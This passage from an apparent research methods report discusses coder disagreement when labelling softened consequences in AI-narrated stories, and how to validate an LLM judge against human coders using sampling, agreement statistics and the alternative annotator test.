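A label table that puts the coders' entries for each at-risk moment side by side helps show why they disagree, because different causes of disagreement produce different patterns in it. The table includes both severity ratings, the softening label, the standard for due severity and any earlier sentence the coder copied out to explain the outcome.

| What coders disagree about | Sign in the label table | Remedy |
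|---|---|---|
| Whether the danger was real | Only one coder lists the moment | A rule |
| What should have happened | Due severity differs, depicted severity matches | A rule with examples |
| Whether the luck was foreshadowed | Severities match, but only one coder accepts an earlier sentence as preparation | A rule, and sometimes none |
| Who caused the rescue | One coder writes "rescue", the other "earned by the player" | A split category |
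| Whether the harm was only postponed | One coder closes the entry, the other leaves it open | A rule and a split category |
| What the genre permits | Coders name different standards throughout the same story | A rule or more context |
| How much earlier text was read | Mismatches increase when the evidence is many turns back | More context |
| Nothing, because one coder made a slip | Isolated mismatches without a pattern | No new rule |

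Coders can disagree about whether a danger was real. The guards have sworn to kill the climber. Coder A believes them, but B thinks they are boasting and doesn't list their approach as an at-risk moment, so B's severity ratings and softening label are also missing. This is a single disagreement that looks like several, and Schouten and colleagues would call it conditional. The codebook could include a rule that a threat counts if the characters who made it have the means to carry it out. Disagreement this early in the process is common in narrative work. *A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement* (2022) reports an average kappa of 0.70 on whether a passage belonged to the plot, before annotators had to choose between kinds of plot element.

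Coders can disagree about what should have happened. Both coders rate the sprained wrist 2, but A gives the fall a due severity of 4 and B gives it a 2. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes adjacent errors on a scale, which usually reflect an unclear boundary between neighbouring levels, from distant ones. If B had given the fall a 3, the ratings would be adjacent and the label wouldn't change, because the wrist injury is milder than either. A 4 and a 2 suggest that the coders imagined different falls. If B's ratings are lower for most falls, the codebook needs sample falls with fixed ratings. If the coders differ only on this fall, B may have missed that the courtyard is stone.

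Coders may disagree about whether the luck was foreshadowed. If an earlier turn mentioned market stalls in the courtyard, and A copied that sentence but B left the space blank, B may have overlooked it, and pointing it out could settle the matter. If both copied the sentence and still disagree, they disagree about whether stalls imply awnings. Asking whether the player could have planned around an awning will help in many such cases, but no general rule will settle the rest. *A Decomposition-Based Approach* describes annotators who disagreed over a sentence about a brand's "rebranding" for the luxury market because they read that one word differently. A formal definition would hardly have resolved their disagreement.

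Coders may disagree about who caused a rescue. In the original scene the player wrote only that the climber keeps going, so the model clearly added the awning. Suppose the player had also written that she pushes off from the wall towards the stalls as she falls. Coder A credits the player's quick thinking, but coder B says the model still chose to put an awning there. With a single label, they have to decide which contribution matters more. The codebook can instead have one column for what the player did and another for whether the awning was already established. Both coders can then record the same facts, and a written rule can turn them into a label.

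Some evidence suggests that causes are difficult to code. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) compared labels that its author had reviewed with labels from *StoryScope* for 200 stories. One of the three areas with the most mismatches was how explicitly a story states its causes. Because the study did not compare independent human coders, this shows only that the question is open to different answers. Huang and colleagues found that annotators agreed more on the immediate causes of inflation (alpha 0.44) than on whole chains of causes (alpha 0.32 on the same type of measure). Coders of softening should therefore name the immediate cause of a rescue first.

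**Coders disagree about whether a harm was cancelled or only postponed.** Coder A reads the guards' warning as a second chance and closes the entry, while Coder B expects the guards to come back and leaves it open. A fixed waiting limit settles when to close the entry, and separate labels for "cancelled" and "postponed" let coders record what happened in the meantime. *Annotating High-Level Structures of Short Stories and Personal Anecdotes* (2017) also reports problems with endings. Its pairwise kappas were only 0.39 to 0.42, and annotators tended to confuse a story's resolution with its evaluation and aftermath.

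Coders can disagree about what a story's genre permits. If one judges the story as a comic adventure and the other judges it by real life, they will disagree about most of its injuries. A run of mismatches in one story, all in the same direction, is a sign of one disagreement about genre rather than many about injuries. The remedy is to show both coders the author's description of the world and have them follow the codebook's ranking of standards. If the description names two genres, such as comedy and horror, they may still disagree.

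**Coders may disagree because they read different amounts of earlier text.** If turn 3 established that the captain wants prisoners alive, a coder who began reading at turn 35 would not know why the guards show mercy in turn 40. Both coders should have the whole transcript, but long texts are harder to code. Huang and colleagues' annotators said that in longer articles, some over 1,000 words, they tended to miss relevant passages or mark too much text. When the researchers had software highlight possible passages in advance, the annotators reported less effort and still added 41% of the events in the final data themselves. A softening study could highlight earlier mentions of armour, promises and injuries in the same way. However, coders who see the same highlights may also overlook the same unhighlighted facts, which would raise their agreement without making the labels more accurate.

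**Simple oversight.** B meant to write 2 and wrote 3, or skipped the sentence about the stranger. The coder will usually recognise the mistake at once. In *ToxiREX*, errors explained mismatches on 2% to 21% of the comments, depending on the question. A new rule wouldn't help. Coders can correct the slip in the final data, but the reliability calculation should keep the original label because the main coding will contain similar slips. Shorter sessions may help, and *Achieving Reliability* recommends sessions of no more than an hour and a half in the early rounds.

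### One label or several?

Some disagreements will remain after researchers improve the coding rules and correct coders' slips. Researchers can then choose a single label for each moment by discussion, majority vote or an adjudicator's decision. This assumes that each moment has a right answer, which is plausible when, for example, a stated rule makes a fall fatal but the climber walks away.

The other response is to keep all the labels. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the material rather than mistakes. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) explains that the term "human label variation", introduced by Plank (2022), treats such differences as plausible and meaningful. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study in which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked annotators whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement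 persisted as they collected more ratings, which should have produced a clear majority if the disagreement had been only random noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of preferences between model answers, where annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

In *ARGUS* (2026), seven students decided whether online comments contained a story, and their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.40. The researchers then ranked the students by how often they saw a story, to test whether their views were consistent. *ARGUS* concludes that the disagreement reflects stable perspectives. That is plausible, but stability doesn't make a reading legitimate, since a coder who has misunderstood a rule may misapply it consistently.

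Unclear instructions can also produce stable differences between coders. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) notes that texts can express emotion openly or indirectly, and that guidelines rarely say which kind of evidence counts. The guards "look at her for a long moment" before letting the climber go. One coder may infer pity from that look and accept it as a reason for mercy, while another accepts only reasons stated in the story. Until the codebook specifies which evidence counts, it is too early to call this a difference of perspective.

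*The Hermeneutic Profit of Annotation*, a paper from literary studies, accepts that interpreters may disagree but says it must be possible to check whether they have adequate reasons, such as an ambiguous text. Coders labelling softened consequences can show their reasons by citing a sentence from the story and a rule from the codebook. If two coders can both do this and still disagree, researchers have good reason to keep both labels.

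The choice can greatly change the softening rate. Suppose five coders label 100 at-risk moments for each of two models. For both models, all five call 30 moments softened and 50 fair, but they disagree on the other 20. For the first model, two coders call each disputed moment softened, and for the second model three do.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 30% | 50% |
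| Average of all labels | 38% | 42% |

Majority vote turns a difference of one coder per disputed moment into a gap of 20 percentage points. The average gives a gap of 4 points, which better describes how differently the five coders saw the two models. The average is the expected rate from a randomly chosen coder in this group. It doesn't mean that exactly 38 events were softened.

A single label is better when the question has a definite answer, such as whether the narration broke a stated rule or contradicted a dice roll. The full set of coders' labels is more informative when how severe a consequence should be depends on genre or a character's motives, or when the researchers want to know how readers would see the outcome. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical check of whether the labels in a task fit one shared truth or structured differences between individuals.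 A softening study could apply this check to each form of softening separately, since injuries under a stated rule may have one answer while second chances often don't.

Keeping every label shows how opinion is divided on a particular moment only if there are enough coders. If 80% of all possible coders would call a moment softened, two coders chosen at random will disagree about it 32% of the time, and opinion will then look evenly divided. With two or three coders, researchers can report how often each coder labels moments as softened, but they can't say much about the division of opinion on any one moment.

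### What adjudication can hide

Adjudicated labels look clean even when the codebook was unclear. In *Argumentation in Waltz's "Emerging Structure of International Politics"* (2024), which is unusually open about this, two experts labelled an essay on international relations and then settled every disagreement by discussion, without a third expert. They resolved most disagreements about how the arguments connected in favour of the annotator who had worked with the scheme for longer. That annotator may well have been right, but the outcome could also mean that the written instructions left out part of the scheme that this annotator knew. In another part of the coding, the researchers found a systematic error in assigning one category over another, which they attribute to oversight after repeated changes to the instructions.

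Discussion can also produce agreement for reasons unrelated to the text. Halpin mentions coders who defer to a senior colleague, trade concessions or compromise because of a deadline. He recommends that a data manager who didn't code the material review both coders' explanations and choose a solution that new coders could also apply.

In a softening study, the adjudicator should have to name the rule that decides each case. Suppose coders A and B disagree about 30 moments, and the adjudicator sides with A on 24 of them. If a written rule supports A each time, B needs more training. If the adjudicator can't point to a rule, the codebook has a gap. The researchers should fill it and test the new version with a new coder on new transcripts. They should also publish the original labels with the adjudicated ones, so that readers can see how much the softening rate changed and whose judgement changed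 it.

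## How well do LLM judges match people when labelling stories?

Labelling thousands of at-risk moments takes people a long time, so researchers may want an LLM judge to label most of them. No published study has tested a judge on softening events, but several have compared judges with people on similar labels. Judges tend to match people closely when the text states the answer, and less closely when a reader has to infer it.

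### Did the guessed ending happen?

Sui and colleagues ran the closest test on fiction. Their measure of tension uses a judge, the small open model Qwen3-8B, to decide whether a guess about a story's ending matches what happens. Three humanities scholars checked the judge on 600 guesses about six model-written stories, with two of the three labelling each guess.

The two scholars agreed on 70.5% of the guesses, with a kappa of 0.395. The judge matched the "human majority" on 68.3%, with a kappa of 0.362, and Sui and colleagues conclude that it is almost indistinguishable from another human annotator. But two scholars form a majority only when they agree, so the 68.3% covers 423 guesses and leaves out the 177 on which the scholars disagreed, while the 70.5% covers all 600. When the judge is compared with individual scholars on all the guesses, which is fairer, it does clearly worse than a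 person.

| Comparison | Guesses | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scholar with another | 600 | 70.5% | 0.395 |
| Judge with individual scholars | 600 | 62.9% | 0.257 |
| Judge with two scholars who agree | 423 | 68.3% | 0.362 |

Some of this gap may come from differences in the instructions. The scholars' guide had strict instructions to accept a guess only if its specific event occurred. The judge was prompted to accept a guess that got the broad direction right, including one that only matched the emotional arc. This difference may help explain why the judge accepted 88 guesses that both scholars rejected, but rejected only 46 that both accepted.

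One guess the judge wrongly accepted was about a lighthouse keeper's death. In the guess, someone finds him curled in his chair with the light out, but nobody dies in the actual story. Sui and colleagues explain that the guess matched the story's imagery but not its events. An LLM judge labelling softened consequences could make the same mistake if it took grim narration for a harmful outcome.

The judge also did poorly in the last third of the stories, where the text often settles what happens to the characters. The scholars agreed most there, with a kappa of 0.495. The judge's kappa was only 0.271, even though this figure leaves out the guesses that divided the scholars.

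Its mistakes also differed between groups of stories. Three of the six stories came from a plain prompt and three from a method that plans the plot first. Based on the judge's labels, 67% of guesses were wrong for the plain stories and 69% for the planned ones, so the planned stories seemed slightly harder to predict. Sui and colleagues' estimates from the scholars' labels were 67% and 58%, which reverses the order. They treat this as a warning rather than a finding, because the differences for single stories, each based on only 100 guesses, vary by up to 24 percentage points in either direction. A softening study that compares two narrating models could have the same problem if the judge makes more mistakes with one model's style.

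### Why ratings of whole stories look more reliable

Five scholars also rated from 1 to 5 how well each of the six stories held its tension. Sui and colleagues report an ordinal alpha of 0.93 for these ratings, far above the kappa of 0.395 for single guesses. They publish the ratings, so readers can check the figure.

| Story | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 3, 2, 4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |
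| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 2, 3, 1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 3, 1, 3 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |

The squared difference between two ratings of the same story averages 1.10. For two ratings drawn from the whole pool, it averages 3.16. With squared distances, therefore,

alpha = 1 − 1.10 ÷ 3.16 = 0.65

Krippendorff's ordinal distance gives 0.56. The reported 0.93 appears to be a mistake.

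Other results in the same paper fit the lower values. The average weighted kappa between pairs of scholars is 0.65. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones, is 0.66. With five raters, that means two scholars' rankings have an average correlation of (5 × 0.66 − 1) ÷ 4, or about 0.57. This would be surprisingly low if alpha were 0.93.

The paper doesn't show the calculation. Dividing the observed disagreement an extra time by six, the number of stories, would turn 0.56 into 0.926, matching the reported value to three decimals. The same mistake would give 0.95 for the panel without its most divergent member, but Sui and colleagues report roughly 0.96, so this explanation is only a guess.

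Another of their high figures is correct, but it describes the average of five ratings. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between stories. It is 0.68 for one scholar and 0.91 for the average of all five. If one rater has reliability *r* and the raters' errors are independent, the average of *k* raters has

reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = (5 × 0.68) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.68) = 0.91

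Averaging helps because one scholar's harsh rating and another's generous one partly cancel. It doesn't remove an error that all five share.

Whole-story ratings have two further advantages over single-event labels. A reader who rates a whole story draws on many passages, so misreading one of them matters little, whereas a person who gives a yes or no on whether one guess came true has no other passages to make up for a misreading. Sui and colleagues also chose the six stories to range from predictable to unpredictable, which gave the scholars large differences to detect.

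Ratings can be unreliable even when averaged across annotators. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three annotators rated stories on criteria from narrative theory without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Their averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.36 to 0.67, depending on the criterion. These figures imply that a single annotator's ratings would have a reliability of about 0.16 to 0.40. A review of the disagreements found that the annotators often had different but valid readings of the same text.

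Five coders could therefore produce a reliable average softening rate for each transcript even if they often disagree about particular moments. Researchers could use that average to compare transcripts, but they would still lack dependable reference labels for testing a judge on individual moments.

### Explicit statements are easier than inferences

A study outside fiction separates explicit and inferred labels more clearly. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) collected 32,340 replies that 14 models gave after a user challenged their answers. An LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled four aspects of each reply and marked whether it contained an explicit apology. One expert labelled 320 of the replies with the same codebook, and a second expert independently labelled 100 of those.

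| Label | Two experts (kappa) | Judge and expert (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit apology | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| How the reply treats the user | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Whose authority it relies on | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| What support it gives | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| What happens to the original claim | 0.54 | 0.52 |

A reader can identify an apology from the reply alone, but to label what happened to the claim, they have to compare the reply with the model's earlier answer and decide whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. This is similar to comparing the injury a story depicts with the injury that should have followed from its events.

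An easy label, such as whether a reply contains an apology, can't replace a harder one, such as whether the reply withdraws the original claim. Of the replies that contained an apology, 59% kept the claim. Similarly, a narrator can describe blood and pain at length and still give the character only mild consequences.

Mean kappa over the four aspects, excluding the apology, was 0.67 between the judge and an expert and 0.58 between the two experts. The judge isn't necessarily more accurate than a person, because the 0.67 measures its agreement with one expert on 320 replies, while the 0.58 comes from 100 replies.

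*LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used stories that children and adults told from sets of pictures. Two trained people and four language models marked which of 17 story elements appeared in each of 64 transcripts. Overall, the two people had a kappa of 0.87 with each other, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, had an average kappa of 0.79 with them. Agreement varied widely by type of element.

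| Element | Example | Two people (kappa) | Models with people, average (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | "One day" | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Outcome | The dog got the sausages | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Reaction | The dog was disappointed | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Goal | The dog wanted the sausages | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Internal state that starts the action | The dog was curious | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Attempt | The dog was grabbing the sausages | 0.73 | 0.45 |

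People agreed very well on reactions, so feelings are not always hard to label. Attempts were harder because they overlap with goals and outcomes. The same dog and sausages, and similar verbs, can appear in all three, so the coder has to tell wanting from trying and trying from succeeding. One small model also lowered the averages. The other models' kappas for goals range from 0.67 to 0.79.

The good result for outcomes probably overstates how well LLM judges would match people on softening. The annotators knew what the pictures showed, and a scoring key listed examples of acceptable answers for every element. A coder reading a model's improvised story has no such key. The label also records only whether the speaker mentioned the outcome, not whether the outcome was milder than it should have been.

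Some inferred qualities are easier to label than this pattern suggests. Liu and colleagues describe a test in which people and language models rated the psychological depth of stories. Agreement among the people reached an alpha of 0.72. The models' ratings correlated with the people's at 0.51 on average and at 0.68 for empathy, which requires inference. However, correlation is a more lenient test than agreement.

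*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer judge, gpt-6-sol. The judge picked out the main events in stories and labelled whether each one changed a character's mind, a relationship or the story world. Three people reviewed its work on 30 stories, and at least two of them accepted 91.9% of its events. On the 175 events that all three accepted, the judge's kappa with the reviewers' majority label ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across the three kinds of change.

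These numbers are encouraging for a judge that labels outcomes, but the kappas cover only events that everyone accepted, which are probably the clearest. The human labellers also started from the judge's list, so the 91.9% doesn't show how many events the judge missed.

### Matching a low human baseline

Alnasser and colleagues' judge had a kappa of 0.52 with the expert when labelling what happened to the original claim, and the two experts had a kappa of 0.54 with each other. The similar kappas show that the judge and the experts all found the label difficult, but not that they found the same replies difficult or that any of them was right. They therefore don't establish that the judge was as good as a person.

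An LLM judge can agree with each coder as often as the coders agree with each other, yet still differ from both on many moments where they agree. In an invented example with yes-or-no labels, two coders agree on 70 of 100 moments, and the judge agrees with each coder on 70. On the 30 moments where the coders differ, the judge's label must match one of them, so it matches each coder on 15. The judge's other 55 matches with each coder come from the 70 moments where the coders agree, so it differs from both on the remaining 15.

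Alnasser and colleagues found that, where both experts gave the same label, the judge matched them on 84% to 96% of replies for the other aspects, but on only 44.9% for the claim. When they merged the four claim labels into two, "kept" and "dropped", the figure rose to 85.2%. The judge usually agreed with the experts on whether a model had given up its claim, but often disagreed on how far it had retreated.

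The 44.9% may exaggerate the problem, because the 100 replies may have been unusually hard. The experts agreed on the claim label for 69 of them, and the judge matched the experts on 31 of those 69. Even if it had also matched the first expert on all 31 disputed replies, it would have matched that expert on only 62 of the 100, compared with 71% of the full 320. The result still shows why researchers should look separately at the cases where people agree, which a comparison of two kappas doesn't do.

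### Validation in interactive stories

Two recent evaluations use LLM judges on interactive stories, a setting closer to softened consequences in model narration. Neither reports how often its judge and a person independently gave the same label.

In *NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), nine models narrated stories for eight simulated users. Three LLM judges scored the resulting 72 episodes on 11 qualities, such as coherence and empathy. Separately, 12 people played stories based on their own experiences and gave 80 sets of ratings. The researchers ranked the models by these ratings and compared the result with the judges' rankings. People and judges put the same two models at the top but ranked the middle models differently. Their average scores differed most on the user's experience, especially on whether the person would use the system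 again.

This comparison shows that the judges can help screen models roughly. It can't show whether they score a given episode correctly, because errors on individual episodes may cancel out in a model's average. Huang, Ma and colleagues don't report how well the judges agreed with people on individual episodes, or how well people agreed with each other. Since the participants supplied their own experiences, two people probably never rated the same episode, so there is no baseline of human agreement to compare the judges with.

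The three judges also differed greatly in severity, with average scores of 1.97, 3.22 and 3.58 on the five-point scale. If a judge is equally harsh towards every model, the ranking stays the same. Severity affects a softening rate more, because a judge that labels doubtful outcomes as fair will produce a lower rate for every model.

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* uses a checker that is closer to what a softening study needs. After each turn, the checker compares the narration with a list of established facts and a list of plot commitments. If it finds a contradiction and a second check confirms it, the game ends. The checker uses lists because evaluators who have to infer the facts from a transcript may disagree about them, as may coders who have to judge how severe a consequence should have been.

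To validate the checker, experts reviewed the final results of 100 games that GPT-4o-mini narrated. They disputed four of the reported contradictions of fact, all borderline cases about whether something in the story, or what a character knew, had changed. They found no errors in the other two categories, broken commitments and ignored player actions.

This suggests that false alarms were rare. But reviewing reported contradictions doesn't reveal the ones the checker missed, and the second check can't recover those. It can only add to them by cancelling correct reports. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* doesn't report a miss rate, any independent labelling by people or a measure of agreement between the experts. If researchers validated a softening judge this way, they might find fair consequences, such as a bruise, that it had wrongly labelled as softened, but they would learn little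 about the softened ones it had missed, such as rescues.

The benchmark also compared three models as the checker, with GPT-4o-mini still narrating. The share of games with a broken commitment was 26%, 32% or 41%, depending on the checker. The checkers' summary figures correlate at 0.96 or more, but this mostly shows that the same kinds of problem were common in each checker's results. The checkers could still have flagged different games. Without independent human labels, there is no way to tell which percentage is closest to the truth.

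### Which softening labels would be easy for a judge?

No one has tested the labels in the next table, so the expected difficulty is an inference from the studies above. The questions come from the climber's scene.

| Question for the judge | Closest tested label | Expected difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Did the climber survive the fall? | Story outcome (Zhao and colleagues) | Low, if the narration says so |
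| Did the guards let her go? | Explicit apology (Alnasser and colleagues) | Low |
| How much milder was the injury than it should have been? | What happened to the claim (Alnasser and colleagues) | High |
| Did the guards have a reason for mercy? | Goals and internal states (Zhao and colleagues) | High |
| Did an earlier turn establish the awning? | None | Unknown |

The awning case is hard to classify. The sentence that mentions the awning may be explicit, but the judge has to find it, perhaps forty turns back, and decide whether it prepared the rescue. None of these studies measured how well LLM judges and people agree on that kind of task.

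A softening label usually combines easy and hard questions. A judge may find every scene in which guards release a prisoner and still label second chances badly, because that label depends on whether the guards had a reason. It is therefore safer to have the judge answer the questions separately and to report its agreement with people on each one, because an overall figure can hide weak agreement on the hard questions, as it can with human coders. When Alnasser and colleagues tried GPT-5.4-mini as a second judge, its average kappa was 0.67, the same as the first judge's, but its kappa for what happened to the claim was 0.40, compared with 0.52 for the first judge.

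## What must an LLM judge pass before it replaces a human coder?

An LLM judge can replace a human coder only if it labels new transcripts about as well as a trained person for every narrating model. High overall agreement doesn't show this. If 5% of at-risk moments contain a softening event, a judge that never labels anything as softened will still agree with careful coders about 95% of the time.

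### Keeping the test set out of sight

Before anyone writes the judge's prompt, the researchers finish the codebook and divide the transcripts into a development set and a test set. They use the development set to write and improve the prompt, and nobody looks at the test set until the prompt is final. All playthroughs of the same story belong in the same set. Otherwise, a prompt writer who has seen a climber fall in a development playthrough may add an instruction that happens to suit a test playthrough of the same story.

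The researchers then freeze everything that could change the labels, including the codebook, the prompt, the model version, its settings and the amount of earlier text the model receives. They also write down what result would count as a pass. If the judge fails and they rewrite the prompt, they need new test transcripts, because with enough attempts on the same ones, a prompt could pass by luck. For example, if twenty prompts were each 80% accurate and made unrelated errors, the best would score about 87% on a test of 100 moments.

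People should label the test set without seeing the judge's answers. Reviewers who start from the judge's list, as in Jung and colleagues' study, can't show what the judge missed.

A model that runs on a company's servers can change even when the prompt stays the same. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity* that providers update such models, sometimes without announcing it. A long study should therefore rerun the judge on a small, fixed part of the test set every few weeks.

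### Testing detection and labelling separately

An LLM judge that works from raw transcripts has to find the at-risk moments and then label their outcomes. Suppose the human coders list 100 moments, 40 of them softened. The judge lists 80 of the 100, including 32 of the softened ones, and labels 28 of those 32 correctly. Its sensitivity is 0.88 (28 of 32) for the moments it listed but 0.70 (28 of 40) for the whole task, because it did not list eight of the softened moments.

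Researchers can separate errors in finding moments from errors in labelling them by running the judge twice, once on the raw transcripts and once with the human list of moments. If it does well only with the list, people could keep drawing up the list and leave the labelling to the judge.

An overall figure can also hide a weak result for one form of softening. A judge that finds 90% of rescues and 50% of second chances has an overall sensitivity of 80% if rescues are three times as common. Differences in sensitivity between narrators are worse for a study that compares them. If two models each soften 20% of at-risk moments, and the judge finds 90% of one model's events but 70% of the other's, their rates will appear to be 18% and 14%, ignoring false alarms. The results should therefore cover each event type and each narrator separately.

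### How many softening events does the test need?

Only the true softening events in a test set provide information about sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity *s* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the researchers need roughly

number of events = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *m*²

Estimating a sensitivity of 0.80 to within 0.10, with 95% confidence, requires about 61 softened moments (3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.01). If 5% of at-risk moments are softened, people will have to label about 1,230 random at-risk moments to find that many. A sample of 100 would contain about five. A judge that found four of them would also score 0.80, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.28 to 0.99.

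Achieving the same precision for each combination of three forms of softening and two narrators requires 61 events in each of the six groups. That means sampling more than 7,000 random moments, even if the three forms are equally common. Events from the same transcript are not independent, so the actual number needed is higher.

Researchers can reduce the labelling work by including more moments that are likely to be softened. Suppose a collection has 10,000 at-risk moments, 500 of them softened. A first-pass screen, such as a small model, flags 1,000 moments, and 400 of those are softened. People then label a random sample of the flagged moments and another of the unflagged ones, without knowing which are which.

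| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All moments | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Moments that people label | 200 | 450 |
| Weight of each labelled moment | 5 | 20 |
| Softening events among them | 80 | 5 |
| Events that the judge finds | 72 | 2 |

The weight is the number of moments in the collection that each labelled moment represents. Without weights, the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 74 ÷ 85, or 0.87. This is too high because the sample contains a disproportionate number of flagged events, which the judge finds more easily. With weights,

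sensitivity = (72 × 5 + 2 × 20) ÷ (80 × 5 + 5 × 20) = 0.80

A random sample of 650 moments would give a margin of about 0.14, and this sample gives about 0.12. The gain is modest because the five unflagged events are weighted so heavily. If the screen had flagged 490 of the 500 events, the margin would fall to about 0.08.

The unflagged sample is still necessary. Without it, the judge in this example would appear to have a sensitivity of 90%. If the researchers used the judge as the screen and checked only what it flagged, its measured sensitivity would always be 100%.

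### Repeatable judges that are still biased

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on three existing benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people and judges choose the better of two chatbot replies or call a tie, the judges with about 85% raw agreement had a kappa near 0.48.

Chance agreement can't explain all of that gap. If the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them, so the two are calculated on different items. The result is still a good reason to check which items a published 85% includes.

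A judge's rank on one benchmark was also a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognise objectively correct answers. Researchers therefore can't rely on a general ranking to choose a judge to label softened consequences. The judges tested date from April 2026 or earlier and ran with reasoning turned off or limited where possible, so newer judges that reason at length may behave differently.

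Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges several times on the same items. Qwen 3 8B's repeated runs agreed at an alpha of 0.992, but the model favoured one position, first or second, in about 69% of comparisons. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position close to 50% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and about 62%.

This position bias concerns paired comparisons, whereas a softening judge usually labels one moment at a time. Researchers can still check for a similar order effect by swapping the order of the labels "softened" and "not softened" in the prompt. The judge could also repeat other mistakes just as consistently, such as treating every bloody injury as severe.

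### Which statistics to report

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show that five common statistics are equal when the labels are yes or no: Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations (Kendall's in its tie-corrected form), the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Papers often report several statistics that seem to confirm one another, but a value of 0.69 for all five of these is only one piece of evidence.

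Kappa adds some information to phi. The two are equal when the judge and the people label moments "softened" equally often, and otherwise kappa is lower, provided the judge does better than chance. But the gap can be small, and it doesn't show whether the judge or the people use the label more often. Suppose two judges label the same 1,000 moments, of which 100 are softened.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
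|---|---|---|
| Softening events found | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Fair outcomes labelled softened | 10 of 900 | 44 of 900 |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Phi | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Softening rate (true rate 10%) | 7.0% | 12.4% |

The two judges have the same kappa, but the first would make a narrator look harsher than it is and the second would make it look gentler. The first two rows contain all the counts of a confusion table, which compares the judge's labels with the human ones. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing this table with any agreement coefficient. Readers can calculate everything else from its counts, including a correction to the softening rate.

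For severity ratings from 0 to 4, the correlations are no longer identical, but all of them can miss a judge that is too harsh or too lenient. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges on whether answers matched a reference. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people's scores, but only 27 of those also agreed with people at least about as closely as people agreed with each other. Four of the 27 agreed with people more closely than people agreed with each other. Han and colleagues note that these four might be more reliable or might oversimplify difficult cases.

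### What if the judge can't tell?

A prompt may let the judge answer "cannot assess", for example when the transcript starts too late to show whether an awning was already there. Rao and Callison-Burch describe three ways to treat such answers. Suppose a test set contains 50 softening events, and the judge labels 32 as softened, 8 as not softened, and 10 as "cannot assess".

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Result for the 50 events |
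|---|---|
| Leave them out | Sensitivity is 32 of 40, or 0.80 |
| Count them as "not softened" | Sensitivity is 32 of 50, or 0.64 |
| Keep them as a third label | 64% found, 16% missed, 20% not assessed |

Leaving out the judge's "cannot assess" answers measures its performance only on the moments it labelled, which are probably the easier ones. Counting them as "not softened" treats them as missed events. Keeping "cannot assess" as a third label preserves the most information, and people can then label those moments themselves. In a survey of 24 recent papers, Rao and Callison-Burch found that researchers almost never presented their handling of these answers as a deliberate choice. They also recommend reporting the share of "cannot assess" answers, since a change in that share is often the first visible sign that a prompt has become unstable.

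### The alternative annotator test

None of these statistics says how good is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with each human coder in turn, using the other coders as the standard. The test needs at least three coders and, in their estimate, 50 to 100 items. With coders A, B and C, it works as follows:

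1. Leave out coder A.
2. For each moment, calculate the share of the remaining coders whose label the judge matches, and the same share for A.
3. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as A's, and how often A's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's result is higher than A's minus a margin. The margin reflects the lower cost of the judge, and the suggested values are 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.20 for experts.
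5. Repeat this for B and C, and correct for having run three tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the coders.

Suppose that, over 100 moments, the judge matches B and C better than A does on 12 moments, A does better on 15, and they tie on 73. Counting ties for both, the judge scores 0.85 and A scores 0.88. With a margin of 0.15, the judge wins (p ≈ 0.01), although A did slightly better. With a margin of 0.10, it doesn't win (p ≈ 0.09). Researchers should therefore choose the margin before they see the labels.

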